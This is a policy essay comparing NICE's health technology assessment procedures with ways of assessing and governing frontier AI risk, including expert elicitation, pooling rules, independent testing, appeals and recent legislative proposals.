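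Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Neither result alone justifies adjusting every estimate upwards or downwards.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-term predictions from a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Scoring forecasters on questions about a particular subject may be the only way to know whom to trust on it.

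So narrow steps can be checked, and the checks are informative, but it is much less clear that they improve the final estimate. Among the 77 forecasters in the epidemic survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, still more than a 70-fold range. Giving these 15 more weight would lower the median from 0.3% towards 0.18% but leave most of the disagreement in place.

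Learning the result of the trial changed the estimates only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable, because whether a novice can grow cells in a laboratory is one of many things that determine whether an epidemic happens. A trial can't measure some of the others, such as how many people want to cause one.

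Small errors in the steps can also add up to a large one. The ransomware scenario had ten quantities. If the experts overestimate each by 30%, which a check of any single step might easily miss, the total is too high by a factor of:

1.3^10 = 13.8

Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who have read the same reports may well err in the same direction. Checking the steps also cannot reveal a kind of attack that is missing from the model.

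The reply therefore supports using these models to find the step that matters most, and to compare a safeguard's effect with the same experts' estimate of the risk without it, but it is not enough to justify a threshold in dollars or deaths. A regulator that wanted an absolute limit would need a very wide safety margin and would have to publish how much of the estimate rested on steps that nobody had tested.

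There are more ways to check these estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a standing panel that now predicts smaller incidents and losses from cybercrime as well as catastrophes, and it should be possible to score the predictions of smaller incidents sooner. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before trials of how much AI helps attackers. One of their models already predicts that once AI can do every task in one of the benchmarks, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it locks a firm's files and threatens to publish them. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model. If attacks do rise, the cause will be harder to establish, because AI will have kept improving while criminals and their targets changed their methods.

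## Which accountability structures carry over

An estimate of AI risk is only useful if someone checks it and someone has to respond to it. NICE divides this work among several bodies, while AI developers do most of it themselves.

| | NICE | EU AI Act | California and New York | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies evidence | The drug's manufacturer, with statements from clinical and patient experts | The developer | The developer | The company's own staff |
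| Who criticises it | An external assessment group, then anyone who comments on a negative draft | The AI Office; the scientific panel can raise an alert | Nobody has to before release | Colleagues, and sometimes outside reviewers |
| Who decides | An independent committee, using a threshold range that ministers set | The developer judges whether a risk is acceptable; the Commission can intervene | The developer | Executives, with some oversight by the board |
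| What the public sees | Reasons, evidence, critique and replies, except confidential data | A list of models with systemic risk, and some summaries | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Frameworks and redacted reports |
| Who may object | Anyone can comment on a negative draft; consultees can appeal | The developer can ask for a reassessment or go to court | The state can seek penalties; outsiders have no route of their own | Anthropic's staff can report breaches; outsiders have no formal route |
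| What reopens a decision | A successful appeal, or the end of managed access | The developer's request, an alert, or the Commission's own initiative | A new model, or the framework's yearly update | A new model, or a change of company policy |

### Standard tests and independent critics

The reference case would be the easiest of NICE's structures to copy. For AI, it would be a fixed set of tests for each kind of danger. Every developer would run them with the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and with the model's safeguards switched off. A developer that thought a test was misleading could add its own and explain the difference, but it would still have to report the standard result.

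At the moment, outsiders mostly have to compare policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are useful for comparing promises, but two companies with equally good promises may test their models quite differently.

Proposals for regulation can neglect this part too. OpenAI published one in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that the proposal gave much more detail on how national rules would override state laws than on how to measure capabilities, define thresholds or set up the bodies that assess models.

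A standard test can still be a poor one, as the EQ-5D was for carers. AI tests also become less reliable over time, because a developer can train a model on material that resembles a public test. An agency would have to keep some questions secret and replace the tests often. It would probably need a separate reference case for each danger. Participants at a UK AI Security Institute and OECD workshop during the AI Action Summit warned against applying one standard to every field, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomous AI are much newer.

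Independent critique should also carry over, but it would cost more than in health care. NICE's external assessment group can rerun a company's economic model on an ordinary computer, whereas rerunning tests on a frontier AI model takes access to the model and a lot of computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are already struggling with the cost of computing and the pace of new models. Evaluators who rely on the developer for both computing power and permission to publish can't easily disagree with it, so the government would have to choose the evaluators and guarantee their funding.

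Somebody must also be able to act on the criticism. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology critic Dave Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's reviews with bank supervision. He argues that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. This is true, but NICE's external group can't penalise anyone, and drug companies still take its report seriously because a committee that can reject their product will read it. AI evaluators may not need powers of their own if they report to a body that can block a release.

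### Reasons, appeals and temporary approval

Companies could start publishing better reasons for their threshold decisions now. For each decision, a company could state its estimate, how much its experts disagreed, and whether they disagreed about the evidence or about where the threshold should be. For example, OpenAI could have said which standard GPT-6.1 Astra had missed without publishing anything dangerous.

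Appeals are harder to transfer because they are slow. The Alzheimer's companies waited nine months for a ruling, and an AI developer may replace a model sooner than that. An AI appeal panel could work faster if it heard only complaints about procedure, such as that the company didn't have time to respond or that the assessor didn't consider all the evidence.

A quick appeal panel would still help companies more than their critics, because a blocked model stays blocked while the company appeals, but critics of a release would be appealing after people had started using the model. A short consultation on the draft decision would help critics more than an appeal, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

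Temporary approval works only if it can end. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, though customers who have built products on it will object, much as patients object to losing a drug. Once a company has published a model's weights (its parameters, which anyone can copy and run), no regulator can recall them. In the managed access calculation, waiting was better than early approval when the chance of a successful exit was below about 63%. For a model with published weights, that chance is close to zero, so the assessment has to come before publication.

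If a company can switch a model off, the model's approval should state in advance which result would end the approval. NICE's managed access agreements do not have to do this.

### A staff survey redone by HTA rules

An elicitation protocol would be most immediately useful in company surveys such as Anthropic's, in which 16 employees judged whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Another company that has to make a similar judgement could follow the Medical Research Council's protocol.

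It first replaces the vague question with one that experts can answer with a number: out of 100 week-long research assignments, how many would the model complete to a standard a supervisor would accept? Under the company's policy, the model has crossed the threshold if the answer is more than 80. Six experts take part, three of them from outside the company and with no financial interest in it. After a pilot and training, each expert privately gives a probability distribution for the number of assignments, along with reasons. The share of the distribution above 80 is that expert's probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

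The six probabilities are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 25%.

The company also needs to know when precautions are worthwhile. Say they cost 2.5, in whatever unit the policy uses, and a missed crossing costs 50. If the precautions would prevent all of that harm, acting is right when:

p × 50 > 2.5

p > 5%

The decision then depends on how the company combines the answers.

| Method | Result | Expected loss from waiting | Decision |
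|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on whether a crossing is likely | 0 of 6 say yes | Unknown | Wait |
| Median | 4% | 2.0 | Wait |
| Mean | 7.7% | 3.8 | Act |

The vote asks experts whether a crossing is likely, when it should ask whether the chance is high enough to justify precautions. An expert who puts the chance at 25% will truthfully say that a crossing is unlikely, although precautions are justified at 5%. Anthropic's survey used categories of this kind, so there could have been a strong case for acting even if every respondent had answered "unlikely".

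The median has a different weakness, because it doesn't depend on how worried the most worried experts are. If the 25% had been 90%, the median would still be 4%. The mean, the result of linear pooling with equal weights, suits this decision because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

However, the mean here depends on the sixth expert. Without that answer it would be 4.2%, and the company would wait. The sixth expert may have noticed something the others missed, or may have misread the question. A manager who had already seen the answers could make a respectable case for either method, and would probably choose the one that suited the release date. The company therefore has to fix the pooling rule before anyone answers, and publish it.

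The same applies to follow-up interviews. Suppose the organisers talk only to the sixth expert, who comes down from 25% to 8%. The mean falls to 4.8%, and the company waits. If they had interviewed everyone, the expert who said 1% might have gone up to 3%, which would put the mean at 5.2%. Requiring the organisers to ask every expert the same questions adds a few hours of work and removes an easy way to push the result in one direction.

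This would let an outsider see how the company got from the six experts' beliefs to its decision, and repeat the calculation with other assumptions, though it wouldn't make the experts right. For instance, if the precautions would prevent only half of the harm, the company should act only above 10%. Even the mean is below that, so the company should wait.

### Who chooses the 2.5 and the 50

The six experts' knowledge of AI research gives them no special authority to judge how much a missed crossing would harm society. Koessler and colleagues list three value judgements in setting a limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. If managers can make these judgements after seeing the survey, they can easily undo its result. For example, raising the estimated cost of precautions from 2.5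 to 4 moves the line from 5% to 8%, just above the experts' mean.

The separation between setting a threshold and assessing products against it should carry over, and it may matter more in AI than in health care. As with NICE's range, a government could set the acceptable level of AI risk and let an independent body judge each model against it. The 2026 increase in NICE's range also suggests that whoever sets the threshold should have to publish an estimate of the harm it allows.

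This division is unlikely to be perfectly clean. Participants at the workshop on thresholds pointed out that expressing a limit in numbers can hide the value judgements in it, and that translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability is difficult. That translation needs technical knowledge, so the politicians who choose the risk limit will depend on experts for the capability limit.

### Where AI differs from medicine

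The most serious objection to borrowing from HTA is that HTA relies on correcting mistakes after approving a product. If NICE wrongly approves one drug, other patients lose some QALYs, but good decisions about other drugs can make up for the loss on average. If a wrong decision about AI led to a catastrophe that killed millions of people, nothing would make up for it, and a committee could not reopen the decision afterwards.

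But it mainly affects where the line should be. Who supplies the evidence and who checks it remain the same questions. A government that wants to be especially cautious about disasters can give them extra weight. In the survey example, doubling the loss assigned to a missed crossing to 100 lowers the line to 2.5%, and then even the median would justify acting. Nuclear regulators already work with limits on rare harms. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The gap between the two figures leaves room for judgement, as NICE's range does.

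Nuclear engineers have far better data on failures than AI researchers do. Some participants at the workshop therefore doubted that AI could have similar limits. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss such limits. That is a good reason to start, but the early limits for AI will rest on much weaker estimates.

NICE also has more practice. It evaluates around 70 medicines a year, which gives its committees a body of precedent, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. The number of judgements may not be so different, though. If five companies each produce four models a year, and an assessor considers four dangers for each model, the total is:

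5 × 4 × 4 = 80 judgements a year

These judgements would be less independent of one another than NICE's decisions, because a flaw in one biology test would affect all 20 that relied on it. An agency that supervises only five companies may also get too close to them or depend too much on their goodwill. But with so few models to assess, it could spend much more on each.

A third difficulty is that AI products change. A drug will be the same molecule ten years after NICE appraises it, but a company can alter an AI system every week. NICE has usually assessed fixed algorithms, such as those that help process images, but it expects to assess more general systems and funded a report on how to do so. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI assistant in hospitals' electronic records. The assistant's effects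 depend on which data it can see, whether clinicians must approve what it writes, and whether it can trigger further actions. The supplier can change any of these remotely, sometimes without labelling the result as a new version.

As a result, a good study of the assistant may stop applying to what hospitals are using, which Hill and colleagues call evidence decay. They recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use, and say in advance which changes would trigger a review. Suppliers would submit a plan for managing, testing and announcing changes. For products that change often, access would depend on continued monitoring and explicit criteria for stopping.

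All of this would suit frontier models. An approval could cover one version with specified tools and safeguards, and lapse if the company gave the model a new tool, removed a filter or trained it further. But NICE has not shown that this works. Hill and colleagues rate the version-specific guidance as moderately feasible and put the compulsory change plans in their least feasible group, partly because NICE might need powers it lacks. AI regulators would be trying this at about the same time as NICE, which could learn from them.

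Some AI evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen. NICE handles less dangerous confidential information, mainly prices and unpublished trial results, by showing it to the committee and the external group and removing it from the public documents. The same arrangement could work for AI if independent reviewers see everything, publish their conclusion, and list the kinds of evidence they had to leave out. METR did roughly this with Anthropic, though Anthropic controlled the redactions.

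Secrecy still has drawbacks. In the donanemab appraisal, confidentiality may have kept Lilly from answering criticism of its own data. If the public can't see the main reason for a decision, the process also fails Daniels and Sabin's first condition. A regulator can limit these drawbacks by citing the hazard only to withhold technical details, never to withhold the names of the people who decided, the method they used or how far they disagreed.

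Unlike drug companies, AI developers judge their own products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that an industry racing for customers and investors can regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Lilly and Eisai know their drugs better than anyone on NICE's committee, but they take no part in its decision. This answers the defence that AI developers should judge their models because they know them best. Governments chose to treat the two fields differently, and they could reverse that choice.

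If a bad decision leads to an AI-assisted cyberattack, the victims have no standing in any of the procedures in the table. Patients who lose care when NICE approves an expensive drug are in a similar position, but NICE's committee is supposed to protect them, and the cost-effectiveness threshold represents what they lose.

This protection is imperfect in health care and would be weaker in AI, where no threshold yet measures the loss. One remedy would be a publicly funded advocate with the right to see the evidence and to appeal when a regulator has been too lenient. Victims can also sue after they are harmed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI regulation should not protect companies from liability. But a lawsuit requires an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, and a large enough disaster might leave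 neither.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Almost everyone in this debate wants AI policy to rest on evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They are also wary of calls for evidence-based policy, which they say served to delay regulation and protect the industries in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and propose 15 goals for doing so. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do considerably more.

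The comparison with smoking is a good reason to be suspicious when an interested party asks for proof, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real. By 1965, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers consider evidence from modelling, simulations, attempts to make systems fail, and the history of other technologies, as well as observed harms. The report stresses that the opportunity to shape a technology comes early, and cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

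The case for waiting is stronger than the tobacco comparison makes it seem. Rules written early may target the wrong thing and then stay in place, as the compute thresholds of 2023 have. A simulation can also make a guess look like a finding. The ransomware estimates differed by more than a factor of ten depending on whether people or a language model supplied the figures, and a government that had acted on either estimate would have cited it as evidence for its policy.

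In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the usual reply to calls for patience, that governments move much more slowly than AI. He notes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature takes three years to gather evidence and pass a law, the evidence will describe models that nobody uses any more.

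HTA shows that the effect of demanding evidence depends on what happens when the evidence is missing. If a drug company cannot show that its product is good value, NICE does not recommend it, so the company has a strong reason to run another trial. Under most AI law, a developer can release a model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. The same high standard of proof would therefore keep a drug out of routine use but allow an AI model to be released, and it gives the developer no reason to look for evidence of danger.

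Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AI developers had to meet NICE's burden of proof, this lack of evidence would be enough to hold back a more powerful system.

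It makes more sense to reverse the burden of proof only for the few models that might cross a serious threshold, because most models are not dangerous and delay also does harm. The first Cancer Drugs Fund is a warning for those who want to act early. It acted quickly but failed to collect data, and after four years nobody could tell what it had achieved. A government that sets an AI threshold on thin evidence should name the evidence that would change it, pay for collecting that evidence, and set a date for the review. California's yearly review of its definitions comes closest to this.

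### Amodei's outline for legislation

In November 2026, Amodei published five principles for American legislation. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what the law would require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
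- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

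The outline already provides for independent critique through both licensed testers and embedded evaluators. It also takes the final decision away from the developer, which no law in the table does before release. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one careless company would be enough to endanger the public.

The testing rule could include a reference case, meaning a standard set of methods for testers to use. Without one, two licensed testers could examine the same model in different ways and reach different answers, and companies would choose the more lenient tester. The law should also let the agency assign the testers, as NICE assigns its external group.

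Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. NICE's procedure could supply most of the missing detail, including a draft decision, a fixed period for the company to respond, published reasons and an appeal to people who took no part in the decision. Stanton describes the safeguard as applying to decisions to block a model, but decisions to let one through need it too, because they are the ones that could harm outsiders.

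The last principle most needs a separation of roles. The newsletter *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency. The agency could stop a model that reached a threshold without matching safeguards, an arrangement Parekh compares to a licence to train. If the same agency wrote the thresholds and judged the models, it could quietly adjust a threshold to avoid an awkward decision about a model. Congress could prevent this by setting the acceptable level of risk itself or giving that task to a separate body. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits has a larger gap, since Parekh finds no government role or means of enforcement in it.

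Amodei's waiting period resembles temporary approval, except that it delays the use of a model instead of letting approval expire. According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. The delay alone does some good if the aim is to slow AI's self-improvement. It would do more if the company had to state at the start what it would test during the wait and which result would extend it. An elicitation protocol could also help, because somebody has to decide whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater" than its predecessor's, and Anthropic's survey went wrong on that kind of question.

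### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for what he calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

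The compact therefore already includes independent critique and some disclosure. The announcement does not mention thresholds or specify who would decide that a risk was too high, what reasons they would publish or who could appeal. This is normal for a diplomatic proposal this early. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those standards would be the best place for a reference case.

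Countries may find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how much risk to accept. Health care already works somewhat like this, since England and Spain can look at the same trials of an Alzheimer's drug and decide separately whether to pay for it. The comparison is limited because a Spanish refusal does no harm to patients in England, while a dangerous model that one country allows can be used against all the others. With shared tests, the other governments would at least know what had been allowed.

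Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. An AI company can decline that help and still release its model, whereas a drug company that turned down an equivalent offer from NICE would have little chance of selling its drug to the NHS.
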